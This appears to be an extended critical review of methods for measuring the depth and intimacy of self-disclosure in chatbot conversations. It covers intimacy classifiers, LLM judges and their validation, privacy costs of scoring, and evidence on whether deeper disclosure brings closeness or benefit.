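The instruction to annotators also changed after pilot trials, in which people found it confusing to pick the "most intimate" question, partly because they didn't know what setting to imagine. The final instruction asked which question could lead to the most intimate, deep and personal response in an appropriate setting, so a question's score reflects annotators' predictions of how intimate an answer could be.

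### How much of intimacy is topic

Pei and Jurgens trained several models to predict the scores. A model that used only the words and short phrases in a question reached a correlation of .51 with the human scores, and one that used only the question's mix of 50 automatically discovered topics reached .62. The best model, RoBERTa, reached .87. They first adapted this language model to 3 million unlabelled questions and then trained it on the Reddit scores. According to an appendix, these results are from the validation set, which they also used to choose the final version of the model, so .87 may be slightly too high.

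Squaring the correlations shows that topic alone accounts for about 39% of the variation in intimacy ratings, roughly half of the about 76% that the best model accounts for. Questions about romance are usually more intimate than questions about mobile phones, and a model can learn this without understanding the individual questions. But topics such as finances and weight loss include questions that vary widely in intimacy. Questions about money, for example, range from "How do mortgages work?" to "Are you ashamed of your debts?"

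Pei and Jurgens then scored 80.5 million questions from Reddit, Twitter, books and films. Questions with hedges such as "might" were generally more intimate than those without, which fits the idea that people soften a question when it could embarrass someone. Questions with swear words were far more intimate. Questions between women were the most intimate and questions between men the least, in both real and fictional conversations. On Twitter, people asked close friends and complete strangers more intimate questions than they asked acquaintances. Psychologists had seen the same pattern offline, where people feel safe talking to a stranger on a train because they will never meet again.

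These findings depend on a model that learned to rate intimacy from two people, which is a bigger problem for some findings than for others. Pei and Jurgens interpret swearing as a sign of closeness, but a model that had simply learned to associate swear words with intimate questions would have produced the same result on every platform. The finding about friends and strangers is harder to explain this way, because the model's only input was the question, not the relationship between the people involved.

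Reddit accounts with names such as "throwaway" also asked more intimate questions. Pei and Jurgens call the difference substantial, but the coefficient is .017, which is tiny if it is measured on a scale from −1 to 1. With 12.5 million questions, almost any difference will be statistically significant.

They also suggested that dialogue systems could use intimacy models to match users' preferences or to encourage conversations to move toward more intimate topics. For the second use, a developer would choose what to ask people by predicting their answers.

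### Counting words in statements

Users tell a chatbot most things in statements, so a model that rates only questions covers just part of a conversation. Wang, Burke and Kraut (2016), in *Modeling Self-Disclosure in Social Networking Sites*, trained a model on 2,000 Facebook status updates. Its features include the post's length, emotional words and topics, and how socially close the writer is to the people mentioned. The last feature helps distinguish "My husband can't give up cigarettes" from "President Obama can't give up cigarettes." The researchers deliberately treated length as evidence of disclosure, reasoning that revealing more takes more words.

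The model's ratings correlated at .60 with those of trained judges, as did the writers' ratings of their own posts. One writer gave 5.2 out of 7 to a post about cherishing leftover spaghetti, and the judges gave it 1.7. Wang and colleagues trained the model on the judges' ratings because the writers' were noisy, and because writers can report what they intended but not how others will read the post. Those are good reasons in a study of audiences, but a chatbot scorer trained this way imitates an onlooker's impression, and the user may have felt differently about what they revealed.

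Their rating also combines five answers into one number. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, counted facts, opinions, experiences and feelings separately. It found that a condition with memory especially increased opinions and personal experiences.

*Self-Disclosure in Psychotherapy* (Yu, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, seems to show that word counts can work much better than this. The study recruited 48 people to hold two 45-minute conversations with strangers, one with increasingly personal questions and one with shallow questions. A model then used a person's speech from the last 15 minutes to identify the kind of conversation. It was right 89.66% of the time using word categories from LIWC, but 48.28% of the time, no better than guessing, using scores from BART, a neural language model.

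These results are weak evidence for either method. After exclusions, Yu had 71 transcripts from 39 people and tested on 40% of the transcripts, so the two accuracies correspond to 26 and 14 correct answers out of 29. The model was also trained on the test transcripts and their correct answers. When Yu accounted for which people had talked to each other, none of the word-count predictors remained significant.

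The comparison was also uneven. The LIWC model started from 73 word categories, while BART, which wasn't trained on the task, supplied only two scores, for emotional and insightful disclosure. Those scores capture far less of a text than BART's embeddings (numerical representations of the text's meaning) can, so the result doesn't show that embeddings are worse than word counts.

The most important limit is that the model predicted which set of questions participants received, and nobody rated how much they disclosed. A person who received the deep questions and dodged every personal one still counted as a case of high disclosure. Two results also conflict with common assumptions about word counts. Participants spoke fewer words in the deep conversations than in the shallow ones (an average of 914 versus 1,076), the opposite of what Wang and colleagues assumed in using length as a feature.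 Yu also found that deep talk scored as less authentic on LIWC, as Ferland and colleagues did.

Yang and colleagues' model of negative disclosure in a cancer community was better validated, correlating at .77 with human ratings on posts it had not seen. But they trained it only on public posts, because asking annotators to read private messages would have breached the writers' privacy, and then used it to compare public posts with private messages. As a check, they counted words in both. Negative emotion words were more common in public posts, which supports their finding that people disclosed more there. "I" and similar words were more common in private messages, which on its own would suggest the opposite, but emotion words are the more relevant check because the study measured negative disclosure.

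### From questions to tweets

*SemEval 2023 Task 9* (Pei, Silva and colleagues, 2022) turned to tweets because few texts had intimacy labels and a model trained only on questions might not work well on other kinds of text. The dataset, released for a public competition, has 13,372 tweets in ten languages. Seven people rated each tweet from 1 (not intimate at all) to 5 (very intimate). To help choose which tweets to label, Pei and colleagues had trained a model on the question scores. It reached a correlation of .80 on English questions, but only .43 with the new ratings on a random sample of tweets. Best-worst scaling had no clear advantage this time, with an alpha of .36 in pilot tests, compared with .38 for the five-point scale.

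Tweets can score high for intimacy while disclosing little. "Need a kiss" scores 4.75 and "Love you" scores 4.00, although neither reveals much about the writer's life. *WADER at SemEval-2023 Task 9* (2023) reports that three quarters of the English training tweets score 2.4 or lower, so "Happy birthday!", at 2.60, would be in the top quarter. Raters seem to have responded to the relationship the words suggest, which is a sensible way to rate intimacy but not disclosure.

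Competitors trained on six languages and were tested on those six plus four others. *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 9* (Dadas, 2023) describes the system with the highest average score, which came first in five of the ten languages. In *Text Intimacy Analysis using Ensembles of Multilingual Transformers*, Chavan and Patwardhan (2023) combined several models and scored .72 on the training languages but only .40 on the other four. Translating those four into English lowered the score to .29. They point out that a translator can turn "baby" into the French word for an infant, which is accurate but loses the affection.

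To get more training data, Chavan and Patwardhan also added Pei and Jurgens's questions, rescaling their scores from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 1 to 5. The questions and tweets were then scored on the same range, but the scores had different meanings. A high score for a question means that it could draw out an intimate answer, while a high score for a tweet means that the tweet itself sounds intimate.

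### Different targets and new settings

A question's intimacy, the intimacy of a message's wording and how much a person discloses can differ within a single exchange. Suppose a chatbot asks "What have you never told anyone?" and the user replies "Nothing, love you." The question would score high, and the people who rated tweets would probably find the reply intimate, but the user has revealed almost nothing. If the chatbot asks "How was your week?" and the user answers "I attempted suicide when I was younger", the user has made a grave disclosure in flat wording, in response to an ordinary question. A developer who uses a question scorer on the first exchange would be measuring the chatbot's behaviour and could easily mistake it for the user's.

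In *Measuring the Language of Self-Disclosure across Corpora*, Reuel, Peralta and colleagues (2022) tested how well a model trained on one collection of text works on others whose labels are supposed to measure roughly the same thing. Raters of posts from a cancer forum had judged how much writers discussed their feelings, while raters of a set of conversations had judged whether a message helped them know its writer better. In medical posts, the top level was for specifics such as a diagnosis or a medication, and in Reddit comments the label was for any mention of personal feelings. A fifth collection, Pei and Jurgens's questions, transferred so poorly that Reuel and colleagues left it out of the main analysis.

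The table compares how well models agreed with human ratings in the setting they learned from and in new ones.

| Study | What people judged | Familiar setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens | The reply a question could lead to | .87 (Reddit) | .67 (books), .66 (Twitter), .52 (films) |
| Pei and colleagues | How intimate a tweet is | .65 to .73 (six languages) | .64 (Arabic), .59 (Dutch), .35 (Korean), .24 (Hindi) |
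| Reuel and colleagues | Several kinds of disclosure | .69 (average) | .32 (average) |

In the first two rows, the instructions to raters stayed the same and only the source or the language changed, so a new setting can lower accuracy even when raters are judging the same thing. The size of the drop is uncertain for Pei and Jurgens, who had only 50 questions from each new source. The true correlation for films could plausibly be anywhere from about .3 to .7. In Reuel and colleagues' study, both the texts and the definitions changed, and they attribute the lower accuracy to both. Their medical model had the best result on its own collection, at .85, and the worst average on the other three, at .21, as one would expect if it had learned to spot diagnoses and prescriptions.

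Training one model on several collections raised the average for an unfamiliar collection from .32 to .37, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. The cues that carried over were "I" and words for negative emotions. Both are signs of disclosure, so a scorer that relies on them will do better than chance in most settings, but it will overrate the intimacy of trivial complaints such as "I hate my hair today."

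## Large language models as annotators of depth and sensitivity

An LLM judge, like a human coder, rates depth using a written definition, so the wording of that definition affects the results. Less obvious choices also affect them, such as how much of the conversation the judge receives and what happens when it doesn't return a score.

### Building a judge

One of the simpler judges comes from *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, in which people discussed their careers with a chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every turn on this rubric:

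- 0: nothing about the speaker
- 1: peripheral information, such as a job role or a general preference
- 2: concrete personal experiences and difficulties, with signs of emotion
- 3: highly intimate, vulnerable disclosures about core concerns or crises

On this rubric, the bus message would score 0, the nights message 1 and the car message 3. The promotion message describes a concrete difficulty, which suggests a 2, but a judge could treat self-distrust as a core concern and give it a 3. The flat sentence about a suicide attempt scored low under two of the human schemes, but here it should score 3 because it reports a crisis.

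The researchers had GPT-4o return its scores and a short reason for each in JSON, a format other software can read. They also set its temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer and keeps repeated runs close to identical. Neither choice makes the scores correct, because the model can make the same mistake every time and give a plausible reason for it.

If the software couldn't read the output after several tries, it recorded a 0. This is a poor choice for depth because 0 also means that the speaker disclosed nothing. If the judge answered a message about suicide with advice to call a helpline instead of a score, the deepest turn in the conversation would be recorded as one of the shallowest. The JSON setting should make this rare, but recording a missing value would avoid the problem.

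One result suggests that the judge can recognize an absence of disclosure. When the chatbot had no persona and no instruction to disclose, the judge gave a 0 to all 326 of its turns in the main conversation. But this is the easiest distinction on the scale, and the main analysis depends on a harder one. It counts a turn as deep if it scores 2 or 3, so the judge must separate peripheral information from a concrete personal experience.

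This judge receives one turn at a time. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, instead used a judge that received a stretch of conversation. The conversations came from Character.AI, where people talk to characters that they or other users created. The judge, Meta's Llama 3-70B, had to list the user's disclosing messages and mark each as high or low. Unlisted messages counted as no disclosure.

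The full prompt, printed in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, explains at length what not to count as disclosure. "I am so tired" doesn't count because it is a momentary feeling. The prompt also classifies general statements about preferences as low disclosure, but gives "I like pizza" as an example of no disclosure. The nights message could reasonably get either label.

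*Tailored to you* describes a judge, Google's Gemini Pro 3.1, that works on much smaller units. It splits each message into clauses at commas and words such as "because", then labels each clause as a feeling, an opinion, an experience or a fact. It splits the promotion message into a decision and a reason. Counting the clauses with each label shows how much of each kind someone disclosed, but a shallow opinion and a deep one get the same label.

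Researchers have to compare a model judge's ratings with people's, whatever the design. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about companion chatbots, has a sensible procedure for this, although it coded features of the posts other than disclosure. Three language models coded the posts, and a human coder then applied the same codebook without knowing the models' choices. Human and model codes agreed about 87% of the time. All three models agreed on only about 60% of the codes, and two of the three agreed on another 35%.

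The human ratings used to check a model can themselves be unreliable. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), GPT-4.1 annotated conversations, and two people independently rated 150 user and 150 chatbot utterances. Weighted kappa, which treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one, was .73 for how vulnerable the user's utterances were and .31 for how much the chatbot disclosed, both on scales from 0 to 3. These figures seem to describe agreement between the two people. If so, the low one reflects a problem with the definition of chatbot disclosure more than with GPT-4.1. It is unclear what should count as disclosure when the speaker has no life to disclose, and until people agree on that, there is little to check a model's ratings against.

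### One level from three ratings

Kwok and colleagues break the judgement into smaller questions. Their judge rates each message separately for informational, cognitive and emotional disclosure, which correspond roughly to Barak and Gluck-Ofri's information, thoughts and feelings. Each kind can be absent, present at low depth or present at high depth. A fixed rule then converts the three ratings into a level:

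- Level 1, public: no kind of disclosure is present
- Level 2, preferences and self-information: at least one kind is present, and all are low
- Level 3, personal meaning: exactly one kind is high
- Level 4, emotional vulnerability: two or three kinds are high

The table below applies the rule to the example messages, using the illustrative ratings from the section on human coders. A rating of 1 counts as absent, 2 as low and 3 as high.

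| Message | Informational | Cognitive | Emotional | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bus was late again." | Absent | Absent | Absent | 1 |
| "I prefer working nights." | Low | Low | Absent | 2 |
| "I turned down the promotion because I don't trust myself with people under me." | High | High | Low | 4 |
| "I haven't told anyone, but I cry in the car before every shift." | High | Absent | High | 4 |
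| "I attempted suicide when I was younger." | High | Absent | Absent | 3 |

The message about the suicide attempt still ranks below the promotion message, because a message that discloses one grave thing in one way can't go past level 3. The rule is exact but depends on inexact ratings. For example, a judge that infers pain from the words "attempted suicide" would rate the emotion as high and move the message to level 4.

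The names of the levels can also mislead. Two levels may sound different in kind even though one low-or-high decision can move a message between them. The promotion message sounds like personal meaning, and it resembles Kwok and colleagues' example for level 3, in which someone wants to be a creative director but is unsure of their reasons. Under the rule, it reaches level 4 because both the refusal and the self-judgement expose the writer. If the judge treated turning down a promotion as an ordinary career fact, the message would drop to level 3.

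Level 1 has a similar problem. Kwok and colleagues describe it as public information, including a person's job, which Barak and Gluck-Ofri count as a little disclosure. Yet the judge found no disclosure in 99.7% of the messages written for level 1, so in practice the level contains whatever the judge doesn't count as disclosure.

### Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 as judges

Kwok and colleagues used Phi-4 as their main judge for practical reasons. They could run it on their own machines, without usage fees, and others could repeat the work. The three-part scheme came from an earlier, unpublished study that used GPT-4.1, so they also repeated the generation process with that judge. Each run had 882 turns, and the writing model again had up to 12 attempts at each. These are the shares of turns that reached the intended level:

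| Intended level | Phi-4 as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1, public | 100.0% | 88.5% |
| 2, preferences and self-information | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 3, personal meaning | 76.2% | 71.0% |
| 4, emotional vulnerability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| All turns | 93.2% | 88.4% |

In the bottom row, a turn succeeds if the judge accepts any one of 12 attempts, so the figures don't measure accuracy. A judge that ignored the message and approved one attempt in five at random would approve at least one of 12 attempts 93% of the time (1 − .8¹² = .93), which matches Phi-4's overall figure. Phi-4 was clearly not guessing, because at three of the four levels the writing model needed only about two attempts on average. Still, the comparison contains no human labels, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the judges are equally accurate.

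It does show that level 3 is hard to hit under either judge. The likely reason is that the rule requires exactly one kind of disclosure to be high. A painful fact usually comes with a painful feeling, and adding the feeling takes the message to level 4, while softening the fact can take it down to level 2. In the full experiment with Phi-4, 1,193 of 5,040 turns intended for level 3 never passed all the checks. The versions the researchers kept were too deep in 53.3% of these cases and too shallow in 45.6%, as one would expect with a narrow target.

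The two judges probably draw the boundaries between levels in different places. As the first section described, the writing model needed more attempts to satisfy GPT-4.1 than Phi-4 at level 1, but it needed fewer at level 4 (an average of 1.21, against 2.25 for Phi-4). Both differences make sense if GPT-4.1 tends to rate the same message as deeper than Phi-4 does, though the judges' feedback also differed, so this isn't certain. If it does, a study using GPT-4.1 could report deeper disclosure than one using Phi-4 even if people had said identical things.

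The gap at level 3 is weaker evidence of a difference than the gap at level 1. The design implies about 252 turns at level 3 in each run, so 76.2% and 71.0% are only about 13 turns apart, which could easily be due to chance. At level 1, GPT-4.1 rejected every attempt for about 29 turns and Phi-4 did so for none, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### What 92% agreement covers

Among these studies, Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI study found the strongest agreement between model and human labels. It used three levels of disclosure (high, low and none), adapted from Balani and De Choudhury's levels for mental health disclosures on social media. Llama 3-70B's labels reached 92% average agreement across three human annotators, with a reported Fleiss' kappa of .89.

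It isn't clear which raters' agreement the .89 measures. In a parallel check on summaries of chat sessions, Zhang and colleagues report kappa for agreement among the annotators and a separate percentage for the annotators' agreement with the model. If the disclosure check follows that pattern, the .89 measures agreement among people, and the model's 92% is not corrected for chance. The .89 would still be a good result, since kappas for human coders in earlier studies were often between .57 and .77. The definitions must then have been fairly clear to these annotators, at least for the messages they checked.

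Zhang and colleagues don't report how many messages the disclosure check included. They used 50 items to check a different classifier, which sorted people's descriptions of their relationships with chatbots. If the disclosure check also used 50, 92% would be compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 97%.

The choice of messages to review also matters, because Llama's output contains only messages it labeled as disclosures. If the annotators reviewed a sample of that output, they could catch trivial messages with a high label, but not confessions that Llama had left out. The donated data had 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions, or about 100 per session, so Llama could have missed many disclosures. A sample drawn from all messages would avoid this problem, but it would probably contain many easy cases in which the user says nothing personal.

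The examples in the supplement suggest which cases are difficult. Many high disclosures concern trauma, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and many low ones concern topics like mathematical ability or learning a language, so these are easy to tell apart. But the low examples also include "feelings of gratitude and desire to be worthy of love", while the high ones include "health concerns, work-life balance, pregnancy". These labels may be right, since the supplement gives short descriptions of what users disclosed rather than the messages themselves. Measuring agreement on such borderline messages would be much more informative than a single percentage for all messages.

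Errors in these labels affect only some of the study's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues used the labels to describe what people disclose at each level. They also found that companionship use was associated with lower well-being, especially among people more willing to disclose, but for that analysis they measured disclosure with a questionnaire.

### Rating sensitivity separately

The Character.AI prompt is one of the definitions that merge depth with sensitivity. It makes a message high if it reveals personal details such as age, location or gender, or if it reveals something vulnerable. Consider two messages that a nurse might send:

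1. "My card number's on the hospital account, and the PIN is my birthday, 4 March."
2. "I think I became a nurse so that somebody would need me."

The first message is sensitive because a thief could use it, but it is shallow because it reveals almost nothing about who she is. The second is deep because it reveals something central to how she sees herself, but a stranger could do little with it, so it is not very sensitive, particularly if she is anonymous. Both messages would plausibly get the same high label under the prompt's definition.

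Separate labels for depth and sensitivity would solve this. To label depth, the judge mainly needs the message and enough of the conversation to understand it. To label sensitivity, it should identify the kind of harm and mark the exact words that could cause it (a name, a diagnosis, an address), because deleting a whole message is rarely necessary.

Sensitivity is harder to judge from a single message. Someone might mention her hospital early in a conversation, her shift times ten turns later and the colour of her car after that. A judge that received one turn at a time would not flag any of these details, but a stalker could combine them to work out where to wait for her. Sensitivity also depends on who might read the message. "I'm pregnant" has the same depth whoever reads it, but it may be harmless if a friend sees it and harmful if an employer does. The text doesn't show who will see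 it, so a sensitivity score needs an assumption about who might get the data.

People could also disagree about sensitivity more than about depth, because they imagine different readers. Agreement of .89 on a definition that combines the two doesn't show whether this happens, or how well Llama would do on either label alone.

### Role-play and confession

On Character.AI, fiction is probably the most serious source of error. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of the donated sessions, and risky or dark role-play in 30.7%. A user who types "I haven't slept since I killed him" would be making a very deep disclosure if the words were true, but may be speaking as a character and disclosing nothing.

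Under the prompt's rule for role-play, Llama should ignore descriptions of a character's experiences but count real thoughts and feelings that the user shares. That is the right distinction, but the text often doesn't contain enough information for a judge to make it. For example, a shy user might have a knight admit that he has never felt good enough for his father. This could be a fantasy cliché or a sincere disclosure of the user's own feelings.

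Some of the published session summaries, which Llama also wrote, show how easily role-play can be confused with users' own disclosures. One describes a user "sharing their own experiences" of making high-purity meth, though it was classified as dark role-play in the researchers' topic model. Another, classified as emotional and social support, describes a user who wants courage to carry on a legacy and face an ongoing conflict, which sounds more like a character's problem than a Character.AI user's. Summaries aren't disclosure labels, and both readings are guesses, but the same ambiguity was present in the conversations given to the disclosure judge.

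Among conversations with high disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. These figures overstate how many people were confiding real crises if some of the distress belonged to fictional characters, and they leave out people who needed help if Llama excluded real distress because it appeared in a story.

Human annotators don't solve this problem, because they read the same transcript. All three could agree with Llama that the knight's speech was fiction and still be wrong, since only the user knows. Researchers who collect donated chats could ask participants to mark a small sample of their own messages as true, invented or somewhere in between. That would be a better test than adding more annotators, though participants may not want to say or may not be sure themselves.

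The study of career conversations mostly avoided this difficulty because participants talked about their own jobs and worries rather than hypothetical ones. An LLM judge validated on those conversations could still do badly on a companion app, where much of the same emotional language is attributed to fictional characters.

### Irony, dialect, context and length

The Character.AI prompt also tells Llama to skip sarcastic replies that offer no meaningful insight into the user. This removes a lot of noise, but some people confide mainly by joking. "Lovely Christmas, just me and the smoke alarm" is sarcastic, but it also discloses loneliness. A judge that applies the exclusion too broadly will score such people as closed, while one that takes jokes literally will score people as more open than they are.

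Slang and dialect cause related problems. "I'm dead" can mean that the writer is laughing, and a judge that misses this will label a joke as a crisis. What counts as private, such as a person's salary, also varies between cultures. Zhang and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States, and the participants in the career study were also English speakers there. The older intimacy models did much worse in Hindi and Korean than in the languages they were trained on. An LLM judge may do better because its training covers more languages, but high agreement in American English is not evidence that it does.

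Like human coders, an LLM judge can miss a disclosure if it doesn't see the previous turn, but if it does see it, it may overrate a reply to something deep. The judge in the career study receives one turn at a time, so it can miss disclosures that depend on earlier turns. Researchers could supply the previous turn only when a message can't be understood without it, or they could score every message with and without it and report how much the results change.

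Length affects scores more directly under Kwok and colleagues' rule, because a message's level depends on how many high ratings it has. "I attempted suicide when I was younger" has one high rating and reaches level 3. "I'm terrified of tomorrow's results" also has one, for emotion, and reaches level 3. Sent together, the two sentences have two high ratings and reach level 4, although their content is the same. Kwok and colleagues restricted their simulated users to two sentences, which limits this effect. However, they used the same judge to rate messages from people seeking support in a collection of human conversations, where there was no such restriction. Some of the difference in depth between simulated and real users could therefore come from message length.

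### Judges that score their relatives

In the career study, GPT-4o wrote the chatbot's turns and later scored them, so it may have rated its own way of sounding open or caring as more convincing than other people's. Any general preference for its own style should largely cancel out in comparisons between conditions, because GPT-4o also ran the chatbot in the conditions without a persona, but it would remain in a comparison between the chatbot and human users.

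Kwok and colleagues separated the roles more when measuring depth, using a Qwen model to write the simulated users' messages and Phi-4 to judge them. For the chatbots' behaviour, such as flattery or validation, they used a panel of three judges (Qwen3-32B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3) that were also among the chatbots under evaluation. Each model had only one of the three votes on its own replies, which reduces any favouritism but doesn't remove it. Recomputing every chatbot's score without its own vote would be a simple check. If the ranking stays the same, the overlap between judges and chatbots probably doesn't matter much.

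### The privacy cost of scoring

Scoring disclosures with a model run by an outside company sends people's most private messages to a party they didn't choose to tell. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by running Llama on their own server and keeping the raw chats there. Participants could also review and redact their conversations before uploading them. For later steps, such as sorting summaries of the sessions, the researchers used GPT-4o, an outside model. Sending summaries is better than sending whole transcripts, but a summary of someone's abuse or addiction is still private.

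Scoring adds a privacy risk. For each conversation, Llama lists the disclosing messages, each with a level and the type of information it reveals. This list collects the painful messages in one place, whereas someone who stole the original logs would have to read about 100 messages per session to find them. A company that only wants to know average depth could keep that number and delete the text and labels immediately.

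Checking an LLM judge raises the same privacy problem that led Yang and colleagues to keep annotators away from private messages. The judge can label such messages without a person reading them, but people must read some to find out how often it is right. The deep and ambiguous messages most need checking, and they are probably the ones their writers would least like a stranger to see. Asking users for permission is the fairest solution, but it changes the sample. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who were more willing to disclose to chatbots were also more likely to donate their chats, so a judge checked on donated conversations is tested least on people who are reluctant to disclose.

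## What a deep score says about closeness and benefit

However well an LLM judge agrees with people, its score only describes what a user wrote. Treating a deep score as good news takes an argument with three premises:

1. The score tracks how deeply the user disclosed.
2. Disclosing more deeply makes the user feel closer to the chatbot.
3. Feeling closer to the chatbot benefits the user.

Better rubrics and checks can make a score more accurate, but they can't make claims about closeness and benefit true, because those claims are about people.

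Even if all three premises hold as tendencies, the argument gets weaker at each step. Suppose scores correlate at .8 with actual depth, depth at .5 with closeness, and closeness at .5 with benefit. If the score is connected to benefit only through these steps, the correlations multiply. The score then correlates with benefit at .8 × .5 × .5 = .20 and accounts for 4% of the variation in how much people benefit.

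There may well be other connections, and then even the direction is uncertain. If depth correlates with closeness at r₁, and closeness with benefit at r₂, the correlation between depth and benefit can lie anywhere in this range:

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If depth correlates with closeness at .5, and closeness with benefit at .5, the correlation between depth and benefit can be anywhere from −.50 to 1 (.25 ± .75). So deeper disclosure could go with less benefit. For example, confiding in a chatbot might comfort a user by making her feel close to it, but also keep her dwelling on the same problems every night. If the harm from dwelling outweighs the comfort, the users who disclose most deeply will be worse off. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* mentions a similar risk between people, called co-rumination, in which a conversation keeps returning to negative topics.

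### Three links between disclosure and liking

The main evidence that disclosure brings people together comes from studies of human relationships. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, Nancy Collins and Lynn Carol Miller looked for three links between disclosure and liking. *Self-disclosure and liking* (1994) reports significant evidence for all of them:

- People tend to like those who disclose intimately more than those who disclose less.
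- People disclose more to those they already like.
- People come to like others as a result of having disclosed to them.

The argument about chatbots depends on only the last of these effects. The first concerns how listeners feel about the person confiding in them. It might explain why a user warms to a chatbot that discloses, but it doesn't explain how confiding affects the user.

The link from liking to disclosure is a bigger problem because closeness may come first. Someone who tells a chatbot in the third week about crying in the car may do so because she already feels close to it. Her depth score would then be a reasonable sign of closeness, but getting her to disclose more wouldn't make her feel closer. The correlation between depth and closeness in chat logs would be the same whichever came first. To find out which did, researchers have to change how much people disclose and see whether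 closeness follows.

Liking also differs somewhat from closeness. A person can like a colleague for years without feeling close to them, or feel close to a sibling they don't much like.

### Thirty-six questions with a language model

Psychologists have a standard way of changing how much people disclose. In 1997, Arthur Aron and colleagues published a procedure for creating closeness in the laboratory, in which two people answer 36 questions together, divided into three increasingly personal sets. The first set includes a question about whether you would like to be famous, and the third includes one about when you last cried in front of another person. The order is not strict, since "What is your most terrible memory?" is in the second set, while a question about which possession you would save from a fire is in the third.

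Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs and humans be friends?*, replaced one of the two people with GPT-4o. They dropped three questions that require seeing one's partner and divided the other 33 into sets of 11. Participants had up to 15 minutes for each set, then rated how close they felt to their partner compared with their other relationships. In the first experiment, 29 young Korean adults believed their partner was a person in another room. Their average closeness on a 7-point scale rose from 2.27 after the first set to 2.68 after the second and 3.52 after the third.

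A second experiment with 53 people found a similar rise. Telling some of them at the start that their partner was an AI made no significant difference. This is evidence that people can come to feel closer to a partner they know is a chatbot, though ratings in the first experiment were below the midpoint of the scale even after all 33 questions.

It is much weaker evidence that depth caused the rise. Everyone answered the sets in the same order, so they reached the most personal questions when they had spent the most time with their partner. People who spent 45 minutes discussing films might have felt closer too, but the study had no such group. Hong and colleagues also treat the question set as the level of disclosure, so someone who answered the crying question with "I don't remember" counts as having reached the deepest level.

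The study is also described as a test of reciprocity, but it instead varied how much the chatbot's persona resembled the participant. In the first experiment, people felt closer to a chatbot whose persona was the opposite of theirs than to one whose persona matched. In the second, similarity made no significant difference. Neither result shows whether the chatbot's own disclosures matter, because no group talked to a chatbot that disclosed nothing about itself.

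The participants also rated how much they liked their partner and how much they would like to work with them on a project. The average of these two ratings rose from 4.63 to 5.30 in the first experiment but didn't change significantly in the second, even though closeness did. A chatbot study that measures only one of liking and closeness could therefore miss a change in the other.

### Feeling understood

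Psychologists who study intimacy don't usually claim that disclosure alone creates closeness. In the intimacy process model, closeness also depends on how the other person responds, especially whether the discloser feels understood, accepted and cared for. Suppose the nurse tells a chatbot about crying in the car. It could thank her for sharing and suggest a breathing exercise, or it could ask what she is dreading when she parks. Her message gets the same depth score either way, but on this model only the second reply is likely to make her feel closer to the chatbot.

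Interviews from Hong and colleagues' first experiment fit this account. Several participants complained that their partner agreed with everything and that its empathy seemed mechanical. One said, "I felt like I was the only one speaking sincerely." That person might have disclosed a great deal, but a scorer could not have detected how the conversation felt.

In the second experiment, Hong and colleagues had the model review its drafts before sending them, write more casually, and express empathy only for worries that its persona shared. Average closeness after the first set of questions was 2.86, compared with 2.27 in the first experiment. Both groups answered the same early questions, so the depth of the questions probably doesn't explain the difference. But the groups took part months apart, and some people in the second group knew they were talking to an AI, so the new style may not fully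 explain it.

Adding warmth doesn't always make a chatbot more responsive. In the second experiment, almost a fifth of the people whose partner had a matching or neutral persona found its empathy excessive. One said it felt insincere because it kept encouraging them whatever they said. A chatbot that praises every disclosure may seem not to be listening.

### Deeper disclosure without more closeness

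*Scaffolded Vulnerability* separates disclosure from response more directly. In group chats, a chatbot asked couples, most of them dating, three questions adapted from Aron's procedure. The questions were about a near-perfect day, a dream they hadn't pursued, and something meaningful about themselves that people often miss. The researchers randomly assigned each couple one of three versions of the chatbot.

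The simplest version only asked the questions. Another also explained why it was asking them, offered choices and replied warmly to what people wrote. The fullest version did all this and then prompted each partner to respond to the other. For instance, after one partner described a dream, it asked the other whether they could do or say something small to help. Before and after the session, participants rated their closeness by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles overlapping to different degrees.

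| What the chatbot did | Depth of disclosure | Closeness to partner | Vitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked questions | Shallowest | No significant change | No significant change |
| Also gave support itself | Deeper | No significant change | Rose |
| Also prompted partners to support each other | Deeper | Rose | Rose |

Vitality here means how alive and energetic people felt. The depth ratings cover only the question phases that all couples shared.

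The middle row matters most for disclosure scores. A researcher with only the coders' ratings would have concluded that the chatbot's support was working and expected those couples to feel closer. The chatbot made it easier to open up, and participants felt supported by it, but this didn't reliably bring them closer to each other. The closeness measure didn't cover whether they felt closer to the chatbot.

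This is the clearest case here in which depth and closeness did not go together, but the study is small. The difference between conditions in how closeness changed had a partial eta squared of .11, so it accounted for about 11% of the variation left after other effects are set aside. The study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was .12 or larger, and small studies often overestimate significant effects near that limit. The analysis also seems to treat the 72 participants as independent. Two people rating the same relationship tend to give similar answers, so treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

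The rise in closeness has two other possible explanations. The couples may have grown closer simply by spending more time on each other, since conversations with the fullest version lasted a median of 79.5 minutes, compared with 32.5 for the version that gave only its own support. One of the prompts also asked people whether anything their partner had shared made them feel closer, and being asked this shortly before rating their closeness could easily have raised the rating.

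The two supportive versions may not have produced equally deep disclosure, either. The difference between them was not significant, but with 12 couples in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Couples who got partner prompts as well as questions showed a somewhat larger increase in all three kinds of disclosure than couples who got only questions, so deeper disclosure might explain a little of the extra closeness.

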